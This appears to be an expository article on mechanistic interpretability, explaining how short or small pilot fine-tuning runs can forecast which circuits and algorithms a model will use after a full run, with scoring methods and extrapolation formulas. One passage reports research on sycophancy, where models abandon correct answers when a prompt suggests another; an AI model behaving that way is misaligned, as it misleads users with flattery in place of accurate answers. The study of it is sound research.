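# Using small or short fine-tuning runs to predict circuit changes in the full run

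## What a pilot run is and what fine-tuning can do to a circuit

A pilot run is a small or short fine-tuning run used to predict the result of the full run. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset than the one first used to train it. Most developers want to predict a test score, but a pilot run can also help predict which parts of the network will carry out a task after the full run, and whether they will use the same method as before. A prediction of this second kind, stated before the full run, is a mechanistic forecast.

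The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms a trained neural network runs. The field's central concept is the circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to perform one task.

### Transformers and fine-tuning

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long vector of numbers. This vector, called the residual stream, passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads from it and adds something to it. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. An attention head at one position assigns weights to the earlier positions and copies over some function of the information there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final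 position into one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A component is any part that an analysis treats as one unit, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a weight matrix.

Pretraining sets a network's weights by training it to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and continues training on chosen data, such as conversations or arithmetic problems. In full-parameter fine-tuning, every weight can change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. It replaces a pretrained matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices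 with few entries. With either method, training begins from a network that already contains working mechanisms.

### Circuits and faithfulness

Indirect object identification (IOI), a small grammatical task, provides an example of such machinery. Given the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Researchers score the answer by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on more than 100,000 sentences of this type and found an average logit difference of 3.56, with the correct name receiving the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

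They then traced how the model does it. The algorithm has three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard the name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already occurred. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) use that signal to make the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Including some supporting heads, the circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. What a head does in the circuit, such as copying a name, is its functional role, which is separate from its location in the model. In GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9 is a name mover; another model may well have name movers at other locations.

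More formally, we can treat a model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, define a circuit as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. Faithfulness is how much of that behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. They run the model on the ordinary sentence, but feed every edge outside the circuit with activations (the numbers that components output) from a corrupted version, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". These activations push the model toward "John". If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is enough to produce that answer by itself. Tigges and colleagues accept the smallest circuit they can find that keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance.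 Such circuits often contain less than 5% of the edges, so the test corrupts most of the model's edges.

Wang and colleagues instead replace the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Their circuit loses 0.46 of the 3.56, keeping 87% of the performance.

A faithful circuit need not be complete. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do not move the name, which they call backup name movers, took over the copying. Comparisons of circuits before and after fine-tuning have to account for these heads, since a head that appears only in the later circuit may already have had the same ability.

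### Finding a circuit by patching

Researchers find out which components matter by intervening on them. In activation patching, they run the model on a clean sentence and a corrupted version of it, and store the activations from both runs. They then rerun the clean sentence, replacing one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. The resulting change in the logit difference is that component's causal effect. Path patching, introduced by Wang and colleagues, restricts the intervention to particular paths from one head to another, which shows which heads use the output of which others.

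The method is sound but slow, because it needs a separate forward pass (one run of the model on an input) for each component on every prompt. GPT-2 small, a tiny model by today's standards, has around 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Write $L$ for the logit difference and $a$ for the activation of one component. The estimate is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion:

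$$L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{corr}}) - L(x_{\text{clean}}) \;\approx\; (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}$$

The left side is the exact effect of patching. The right side is the attribution score, which is the difference between the two activations times the gradient. The gradient measures how steeply the output responds to small changes in that component. Two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of components.

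Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to edges and found that, averaged over three tasks, it recovered known circuits better than slower automated methods. Its estimates for individual edges were much less accurate. On a task about Python docstrings, they correlated only weakly with the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were roughly twice too large. The formula is a linear approximation to a nonlinear response, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to the omitted second-order term. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2, so it makes sense to screen with attribution scores and then patch the leading components exactly. A widely used refinement, edge attribution patching with integrated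 gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the two activations, which requires a few more passes.

### Reuse, replacement and the cases between

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model that already has the IOI circuit. Reuse means fine-tuning keeps the pretrained circuit's algorithm. The name movers may copy more strongly, or more heads may start copying, but the model still finds the duplicated name and outputs the other one. Replacement means the model does the task with a different algorithm after fine-tuning.

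For example, if the recipient were the second name in every training sentence, a model could learn to copy the second name and stop checking for duplicates. It would still answer "Mary" in the running example, but it would incorrectly answer "John" for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

Often fine-tuning keeps the old algorithm and adds components to the circuit. In this mixed case, old and new components can work side by side because they add their outputs to the same residual stream. *TuCo* (2025), a method for measuring how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response, starts from an idealised picture in which each layer adds the outputs of the pretrained circuits and those of the circuits created by fine-tuning. If the added components do the same work as the old ones, the case still counts as reuse, with a larger circuit. If they do something else, two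 algorithms share the task, and how much each contributes has to be measured.

### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) is the standard study of this question. It uses an entity-tracking task, in which a model reads a list of seven boxes and their contents ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and must complete "Box F contains the". The study compares Meta's pretrained Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations, Goat-7B on synthetic arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic with full-parameter tuning. None of them was fine-tuned on the box task, but the two arithmetic models are clearly better at it than Llama-7B.

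Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. They then tested the same heads in the other models, replacing the output of all heads outside the circuit with the average output.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
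| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, full-parameter | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size score about zero, so the old circuit survives in all three models. In the arithmetic models, the same heads do better than before, scoring 0.73 or 0.72 compared with 0.66. The rest of the gain depends on other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, they found 175 heads in each. They describe these circuits as approximately supersets of the original, which slightly overstates the overlap. By their own counts, 54 of the 72 original entries recur in each new circuit, and in the largest group only 27 of 40 do.

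At least some of the additional heads were probably useful before fine-tuning. When the researchers kept only Goat-7B's 175 heads active in the untouched Llama-7B, accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 when they kept only the original 72. The 0.77 is also well above the accuracy of the full Llama-7B, and the researchers suspect this is because the procedure removes heads that work against the right answer.

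The heads kept the same roles after fine-tuning. In Llama-7B, the circuit works by position. Some heads detect the queried box's position in the list, others pass that position to the final token, and a third group, the value fetchers, uses it to look up the object. The role of a small fourth group remains unclear. Prakash and colleagues tested these roles with altered prompts. If a group carries positions, replacing its activations with those from a prompt where the answer is third should make the model name the third object, whatever that object is. The groups behaved alike in all four models, and the roles were divided in the same way in the enlarged circuits of Goat-7B and FLoat-7B.

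The paper introduced cross-model activation patching to find where the improvement comes from. Ordinary activation patching moves activations between two prompts within one model, while the cross-model version moves them between two models on the same prompt. For example, the researchers stored the outputs of a group of heads in Goat-7B, then used them to replace the outputs of the same heads in Llama-7B and checked whether Llama-7B answered better. Patching in the value fetchers' outputs from either arithmetic model raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned model, and patching in the position transmitters' outputs also improved its accuracy substantially.

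Llama-7B's ability to use these activations is good evidence for reuse, since a model with a different algorithm would be unlikely to encode its intermediate results in a compatible form. The localisation is less certain, because the value fetchers write almost directly to the output, so their activations also reflect every improvement further upstream.

A forecaster who predicted "the same circuit as before" would have been right about the algorithm here but would have missed 121 of the 175 heads. The setting also favours reuse, because Llama-7B could already do the task two times out of three and the training data did not target it. Prakash and colleagues say that one task and three tuned models cannot show whether such persistence is typical, and on some arithmetic tasks fine-tuning builds new circuits.

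### Other cases of reuse, and one near replacement

Later work has found more cases in which fine-tuning reuses an existing circuit. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports that a small spatial-planning model depended on direction tokens in exactly the same way after fine-tuning as its parent had. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied sycophancy, using models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". In three of the five models, eight attention heads accounted for most of these switches. Copying the pretrained model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into the aligned model hardly changed its behaviour, so changes to those weights did not explain the difference between the two models. Alignment training had changed when the heads act and how strongly. Gupta and colleagues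 also applied a method related to cross-model patching to successive checkpoints (saved states of a model) from before and after the final reinforcement learning stage. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility to suggested answers.

Clean cases of replacement are harder to find. The closest is in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, by Kong, Lee and Jo (2026). They compared ordinary left-to-right models with versions that further training had converted to masked diffusion, in which the model fills in blanked-out positions using the text on both sides. For each model they kept the 1,000 edges with the highest attribution, and they measured overlap as the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in at least one. On Countdown, a puzzle about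 reaching a target number with given integers, the overlap between Qwen2.5-7B and its diffusion version was 0.008, and the attribution-weighted average depth of the computation moved from layer 16.5 to layer 4.8.

Edge overlap was also low on IOI, at 0.193 for that pair and 0.088 for a second one. However, the computation stayed at roughly the same depth, and Kong and colleagues count IOI among the tasks where the model largely preserves its pathways. Low edge overlap alone is therefore weak evidence of replacement. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, the conversion also changed the training objective, the data and the way the model produces text at the same time.

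### Two kinds of pilot

A developer can save money by shortening the run or using a smaller model. A short pilot trains the full-size model for few steps or on little data. In an extreme example from *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) train for one pass over 1% of the dataset, at 1% of the normal learning rate, and extrapolate the attribution scores from there. A small-model pilot applies the fine-tuning recipe to a smaller model of the same family. The main evidence for this approach comes from Tigges and colleagues, who followed the Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints at many sizes, and found that models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters tend to use the same algorithm for a given task. They studied pretraining, so applying their finding to fine-tuning is an assumption.

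The choice between a short pilot and a small-model pilot determines what can be forecast. A short pilot has the same heads as the full run, so it can support claims about a particular head, identified by its layer and index, but it provides no direct evidence about what happens after it stops. A small-model pilot can run to the end of training, but its heads have no fixed counterparts in the larger model, so only claims about functional roles and algorithms carry over. Either pilot is also a single sample, and different random choices, such as the order of the data, would have produced a different run.

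### Why forecast the circuit as well as the score

Methods already exist for forecasting test scores from short runs. *TuneAhead* (2026) combines dataset statistics with signals from a brief probe run, and in trials on more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs it predicted final performance better than the alternatives tested. That may be enough for someone who only has to decide whether a run is worth paying for.

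But a score describes only the inputs in the test set, and two algorithms with the same score can behave differently on other inputs, as with the model that copies the second name. Wang and colleagues showed that knowing the algorithm can help find such inputs. Since GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the duplicated name, they added a sentence about the recipient ("Mary had a good day") just before the one in which John hands something over, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% on ordinary sentences. They concede that one could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, with enough effort. On arithmetic, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that models tend to answer a verbally phrased problem correctly when they use the same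 circuit as for numerals, and almost never when they use it little. A forecast that fine-tuning will preserve such a circuit would therefore be evidence about how the model will do on question formats that no one has thought to test.

Fine-tuning can also change behavior that the training data does not cover. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. The model began to give way to cues in chat format as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. A developer who tested only the skills in the training data would not have looked for this.

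Some developers also want to train only the components that matter for a task, so they need to identify the ones that will matter after training. Chen and colleagues point out that a model which cannot yet do a task has no circuit for it, so a search before tuning can mislead. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that circuits shifted more when training was restricted to components located beforehand than when it was unrestricted. The paper concludes that the search had picked the wrong components, leaving some that adaptation needed frozen. That is plausible, although a network might also reorganise more just because most of it is frozen.

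## Stating the forecast so that it can be scored

A checkable forecast has to specify what will stay the same and how to measure it after the full run. "The circuit will stay the same" could mean that it will use the same components or that it will run the same algorithm, and fine-tuning could change the components but keep the algorithm. A developer who plans to train only part of a network needs a forecast of the components, while one who worries about unusual inputs needs a forecast of the algorithm and may not care which heads run it.

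### Five levels of forecast

The table gives an example of each level for a model like GPT-2 small, which can already do IOI before fine-tuning.

| Level | Example forecast | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Head 9 in layer 9 will be among the ten heads with the highest attribution scores | Which weights to train and which to freeze |
| Connections | The edge from head 6 in layer 8 to head 9 in layer 9 will be among the 50 strongest | Whether an intervention on that path will still work |
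| Functional roles | Some heads will attend to the name that occurs once and copy it | What to look for when analysing the finished model |
| Algorithm | The model will find the duplicated name and output the other one | Which untested inputs are likely to go wrong |
| Verdict | The run will reuse the pretrained circuit, with 80% probability | Whether to budget for a new circuit analysis |

A pilot can correctly predict the algorithm a model will use but be wrong about which heads will carry it out. In Pythia-160m, Tigges and colleagues found that head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of pretraining and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took its place, and the model kept solving indirect object identification (IOI) with the same algorithm. A forecast from the earlier checkpoint would have missed the change of heads.

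Two circuits can also do the same job with different heads. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compared the circuit a model uses when a text states what is in a box with the one it uses when the text describes something being put in the box. One group of heads overlapped little between the two circuits, yet patching this group from one circuit into the other gave the highest accuracy of any group. This suggests that the group binds objects to boxes in both cases.

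Conversely, a correct list of components may reveal very little about the algorithm. In the Gemma-2 models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found circuits with identical components for IOI and a Boolean logic task, two tasks that presumably need different algorithms.

The connections between a circuit's components can change while the components stay. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked both during LoRA fine-tuning on arithmetic, and *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) summarises its result as stable components with shifting edges. Even a head with a constant role can use different inputs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the recipient's name whether it comes first or second in the sentence, but receives completely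 different signals in the two cases.

### Scoring a list of components

For components and connections, the forecast is a ranked list. Let $P$ be the $k$ components that the forecaster ranks highest and $Q$ the $k$ that rank highest in the finished model. Two common scores are

$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap} = \frac{|P \cap Q|}{k}, \qquad \text{Jaccard similarity} = \frac{|P \cap Q|}{|P \cup Q|}.$$

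Suppose a model has 2,000 components and both lists contain 50. If the lists were unrelated, each predicted component would have a 2.5% chance (50 in 2,000) of being on the other list, so the lists would share 1.25 components on average. If they actually share 16, the top-50 overlap is 32%, about 13 times the chance level. The two lists together contain 84 different components, so the Jaccard similarity is 16/84, or 0.19. Both numbers describe the same result, so one study's top-50 overlap can't be compared directly with another's Jaccard similarity.

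A forecast can easily beat chance. Two random lists of this kind would have less than a 1% chance of sharing at least five components, and less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of sharing at least 16. A tiny p-value therefore shows only that the forecast contains some information, as a list taken from the pretrained model usually would too.

The result also depends on $k$. Pandere and colleagues compared pretrained models with the same models fine-tuned to follow instructions, using prompts that contradict a known fact, such as a claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the Jaccard similarity of the top $k$ edges was 0.67 at $k = 10$, 0.39 at $k = 50$ and 0.35 at $k = 1{,}000$. Someone who chose $k$ after seeing the results could report either good or mediocre agreement, so Pandere and colleagues fixed it in advance.

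Neither score takes account of order within the list. Spearman's rank correlation does. If $d_i$ is the difference between a component's predicted and actual rank, and $n$ components have no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). It can mislead when computed over a whole network, because most components hardly matter but their ranks make up most of the sum. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports this problem with a similar rank correlation. Plain attribution patching reproduced the full ranking of edges from exact patching better than EAP-IG did, but EAP-IG agreed better on roughly the top 50 edges, and its circuits were often more faithful. It makes more sense to compute the correlation only over components that appear in at least one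 of the two top-$k$ lists, although it will then be lower.

The forecaster should also say whether the ranking uses signed or absolute scores, because a head that pushes strongly toward the wrong answer ranks near the top by absolute score but near the bottom by signed score. In Pandere and colleagues' comparison, the correlation for Qwen was 0.65 with signed scores, while absolute scores gave at least 0.82 for every model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard showed in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026) that the measured list is noisy, so even a perfect forecast would not reach 100% overlap.

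### Running the predicted circuit in the finished model

Overlap counts every shared component equally, although a circuit can fail because one essential edge is missing. Hanna and colleagues give the example of the edge from the input to the first MLP. A more direct test is to take the circuit that the pilot predicted, run it inside the finished model, and corrupt everything else. They normalise the result as

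$$F = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $b$ is the whole model's score on ordinary inputs, $b'$ its score on corrupted inputs, and $m$ the circuit's score. If the finished model has an average logit difference of 4 on ordinary IOI sentences and −4 on corrupted ones, and the predicted circuit reaches 2.8, then $F = 6.8/8 = 0.85$.

Here a circuit that makes the two names equally likely would score 0.5, because the corrupted sentences reverse the answer. Hanna and colleagues instead changed the second "John" to a third name, which leaves the original two about equally likely. With that corruption, $b'$ is close to zero and the same circuit scores about zero. So a forecast of "at least 0.8 faithful" needs to specify the corruption.

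The forecast also needs to specify which model the circuit will run in. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* searched for a new circuit at each checkpoint and found faithfulness above 80% on most of its tasks, both before and throughout fine-tuning. This shows that the search worked at each checkpoint. Testing whether the original circuit is still faithful after fine-tuning requires running it in the fine-tuned model, as Prakash and colleagues did with Llama-7B's circuit.

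Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small by running each circuit on the other tasks. Component overlap and cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but most of the agreement came from pairs with very low or very high overlap. For pairs in between, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly, so measuring faithfulness adds the most information there. For example, the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58. The category circuit was 0.61 faithful on capitals, while the capital circuit was only 0.2 faithful on categories.

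Hanna and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the category circuit's much larger size. A circuit predicted from a pilot could also be faithful because it is large. If a forecaster predicts that half the network will matter, the circuit will probably be faithful but the prediction will be almost uninformative, so the forecast should include a maximum number of edges.

The logit difference compares only two tokens. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the full output distributions:

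$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability that the finished model assigns to token $t$, and $Q(t)$ is the probability that the predicted circuit assigns to it. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. If the model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and the circuit gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms), even though both would answer "Mary". Méloux, Portet and Peyrard also measured how often the circuit and the model give different answers. In their experiments this error rate was highly correlated with KL divergence, so reporting both may add little.

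### Scoring roles and algorithms

Scoring lists of components relies on head 9 in layer 9 being the same component in both models. This is a reasonable assumption for a short pilot but not for a smaller model. A model with 12 layers has no layer 20, and head numbers within a layer are arbitrary even when both models have them. A transformer adds up the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so swapping the numbers of two heads, along with their weights, wouldn't change any output.

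Trott (2025) concludes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the minimal standard for calling two circuits the same is that their components perform the same function. He also found that, in Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds, heads that attend to the preceding token appeared at very similar times in training, but their positions were less consistent.

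Exact matching is even less useful in larger models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the most important heads for two tasks within each of several GPT-2 models. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and almost none in GPT-2 XL, though most of the important heads in XL still moved information from earlier words to the output.

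The forecaster can get around this problem by matching components by role and relative depth, such as "name movers between 60% and 80% of the way through the layers". Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, part of an online set of tests for circuit claims, scores the match as the share of the larger model's circuit that has a counterpart in the smaller model's circuit. It treats a score above 70% as a scale-invariant circuit and one below 30% as specific to one size, but gives no data to support these cut-offs. Each role also needs an independent test, because otherwise the forecaster could choose labels to make the heads match.

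Tigges and colleagues provide such tests. They counted a head as a name mover only if it scored above 10% on a test of that function and removing it lowered the logit difference. They scored each step of the algorithm by path patching. For the step in which S-inhibition heads direct the name movers, they divided the effect of removing input from the S-inhibition heads by the effect of removing all inputs that could have influenced the name movers. These shares were generally above 50%. A small-model pilot can therefore support a forecast that names no heads in the larger model, such as "S-inhibition heads will account for more than half of this step".

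For claims about an algorithm, it also helps to state which details may vary. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested one algorithm in three models from different developers and separated the links that should recur from details that each model could implement differently. A link counted as replicated if the same intervention had an effect in the same direction, the confidence interval excluded zero, and a matched control showed no effect beyond noise. Pandere and colleagues also predicted the direction of each effect before intervening. For example, they expected that suppressing heads that promote the prompt's claim would make a model follow the prompt less often. All 36 results had the predicted sign. The tests were not independent, since many used the same heads, but intervening on random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

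A forecast of which algorithm the model will use can also name inputs on which two algorithms would give different answers. For example, in IOI sentences that mention the recipient first, a model that only copies the second name gives the wrong answer. This test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but a third algorithm could give the same answer as either of the two.

### Scoring a probability of reuse

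Deciding whether tuning reused or replaced a circuit requires a rule, and Pandere and colleagues set theirs before looking at the results. If the Jaccard similarity between the top heads before and after tuning is above 0.6, the circuit counts as preserved; if it is below 0.3, the circuit counts as rewired. They use edges only to distinguish subtypes of preserved circuits. The rule also requires a large change in behaviour, because a circuit would be expected to stay the same if tuning changed nothing. After tuning, the models followed the false claim in 22% to 37% of cases, down from 65% to 87%, and all three pairs counted as preserved.

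Qwen passed narrowly, with a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.60. It kept eight of its top ten heads for following the prompt (Jaccard 0.67) and seven of its top ten for recalling the stored fact (0.54). Losing one more head from either list would have put the result in the undecided range.

A rule based on heads can also give the wrong verdict about the algorithm. The enlarged circuit that Prakash and colleagues found in Goat-7B has a Jaccard similarity of only 0.28 with the original. By the cut-offs above this would count as rewiring, although tests of function showed that the heads had kept their roles. Pandere and colleagues compare lists of equal length, so they avoid this particular problem. A verdict of reuse, meaning that the model kept the algorithm, should rest on tests of roles and steps, with overlap as supporting evidence. The rule also has to cover mixed cases in advance, for example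 by counting a run as replacement if the old algorithm accounts for less than half of the performance.

With the rule fixed, the Brier score measures the quality of the probability. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 for reuse and 0 for replacement:

$$B = (p - o)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives reuse an 80% chance scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the full run reuses the circuit and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it replaces it. Answering 50% scores 0.25 either way. A single 0.64 doesn't discredit the forecaster, since a well-calibrated one would get that score in one out of five such cases. Reporting honest probabilities also gives the best average score. If reuse happens 80% of the time, always answering 80% averages 0.16, and always answering 100% averages 0.20.

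### Baselines

Chance is too weak a baseline to be of much use for circuits. In the Gemma-2 models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found Jaccard similarities of 0.62 to 1.00 between the EAP-IG circuits of any two tasks, far above what random lists of components would give. Some components seem to matter for nearly everything the model does. A better control is the circuit for an unrelated task in the same model. If that circuit matches the finished circuit as well as the pilot's forecast does, the pilot has only identified components that are always important.

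The static baseline, the pretrained model's own list of components, is harder to beat and requires no training. In the worked example, the forecast shares 16 of 50 components with the true list, the overlap Chen and colleagues report for their extrapolation on IOI. The easier baseline shares only 1.25, but the static baseline shares 10. The gain over the static baseline can be expressed as a fraction of the possible improvement, $(0.32 - 0.20)/(1 - 0.20) = 0.15$, which means the forecast closes 15% of the gap between the static baseline and a perfect list.

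For verdicts, the baseline is a forecaster who always answers "reuse". Most published cases are reuse, so this forecaster will usually be right. If nine runs out of ten reuse their circuits, always giving reuse a probability of 100% gives an average Brier score of 0.10, and always giving it 90% gives 0.09. A pilot has to score below 0.09 to add anything, even if its verdicts are right 90% of the time.

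A short pilot that stops when it has barely changed the weights will have almost the same circuit as the pretrained model, so its forecast will be right whenever the static baseline is right. On the entity-tracking task, such a pilot would have correctly predicted reuse without detecting anything about the effect of fine-tuning. Only runs in which the static baseline fails can show whether a pilot picks up changes before they happen. On Goat-7B, the baseline was wrong about most of the heads but right about the algorithm, so that run could test a pilot's forecast of components but would be nearly useless for testing its verdict on the algorithm.

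The literature has few cases in which the static baseline fails at the level of the algorithm, so a test of pilots probably has to create them. One could fine-tune on tasks that the pretrained model can't do, or on data that rewards a shortcut, such as examples in which the recipient is always the second name. The test also needs ordinary cases of reuse, because a forecaster who always predicted replacement would get a perfect score on a set made up only of replacements.

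## Extrapolating from a brief run on the full-size model

A pilot has to beat the static baseline, so it matters how much fine-tuning usually changes a circuit. *Navigating by Old Maps* measured this in two open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The researchers trained each model on one target task at a time, together with a general question-answering task it was meant to retain, and repeated the circuit search throughout ten passes over the data.

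### Why a circuit found beforehand can mislead

Their measure of movement, circuit distance, adds up the changes in the causal effects of all the edges:

$$CD = \sum_{e} \left| I_{\text{after}}(e) - I_{\text{before}}(e) \right|,$$

where $I(e)$ is the effect on the output of intervening on edge $e$. In Mistral-7B, attention components moved more than MLPs on most tasks. On an induction task, which involves completing a name that occurred earlier in the text, the distance was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLPs (in units of $10^{-5}$). On a task about factual statements, it was 1.15 and 0.46. Attention circuits also moved further on tasks that the model could not yet do well, such as arithmetic (1.67), than on choosing between "he" and "she" (0.89), which it had largely mastered. But even on sets of 500 examples that the base model answered perfectly, the attention distance was between 0.80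 and 1.06.

These figures don't show that fine-tuning replaced the circuits, because the circuit distance would also be large if every edge kept its function and doubled in strength. The related-work appendix of *Many Biases, One Circuit* lists several studies in which post-training mostly reused the starting model's mechanisms or left them in place. Such findings are compatible with large circuit distances. On the sets that the base model had answered perfectly, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points during training, so part of the circuit change there may be damage.

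For a developer choosing which parts of a network to train, the more important result is that training the base model's arithmetic circuit gave no clear advantage over training random components. The researchers compared training only 800 components from the circuit with training only 800 picked at random. Across circuit sizes from 500 to 4,000 components, final accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 with the circuit and from 0.72 to 0.75 with random components. In a related experiment that trained the model to unlearn the induction task, the attention circuit moved 1.25 with unrestricted training, 1.56 with the located components and 1.59 with random ones. Freezing most of the network therefore seems to cause much of the extra movement, whichever components stay trainable.

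When the researchers instead took the circuit from a finished run, went back to the base model and trained only that circuit, accuracy on arithmetic and on the general task improved substantially. This procedure saves no compute, because it requires the full run first, and they tried it on only one task. But the result suggests that an accurate forecast of the finished circuit would be useful. They also found that circuits located by gradient-based methods changed less during tuning than those located by some other methods (distances of 1.27 to 1.31, compared with 1.55 for a method that learns which edges to keep), and they proposed using gradients to predict the future circuit.

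### From a small weight change to a forecast

Chen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Navigating by Old Maps*, developed a method for predicting circuit changes from a brief run on the full-size model. It starts with a probing run, a single pass over a random 1% of the training data at 1% of the normal learning rate (the number that scales the size of each training step). For IOI, the probing run uses 60 of the 6,000 training prompts and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, while the full run makes three passes over all the data at $10^{-5}$.

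The pilot run changes the base model's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. Its only product is the difference, $\Delta\theta = \theta' - \theta$, which indicates the direction in which training first moves the weights.

The next step is to work out how a move in that direction affects each component's attribution score. Write the score as $E(\theta) = d(\theta)\,g(\theta)$, the activation difference times the gradient. Both depend on the weights. The sensitivity $S$ is the gradient of the attribution score with respect to the weights, and by the product rule it has two parts:

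$$S(\theta) = \nabla_\theta E(\theta) = \frac{\partial d}{\partial \theta}\, g + d\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}.$$

A component can become more important because its activations start to distinguish the clean prompt from the corrupted one (the first part), or because later layers start to rely on it more (the second). For a very small move, the new score is approximately

$$E(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx E(\theta) + S(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta.$$

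A full run consists of many such moves, so its final score is the starting score plus the sum of all the small changes. Computing that sum would require the weights at every step, which are unavailable before the run. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the whole run as one long move in the pilot's direction, ending at $\theta + K\Delta\theta$, where the number $K$ sets the distance. They then apply the trapezoidal rule, which averages the sensitivity at the start and the end and multiplies it by the distance:

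$$\hat{E} = E(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta.$$

Ranking all components by $\hat{E}$ gives the forecast. With $K = 0$, the formula reduces to the static baseline.

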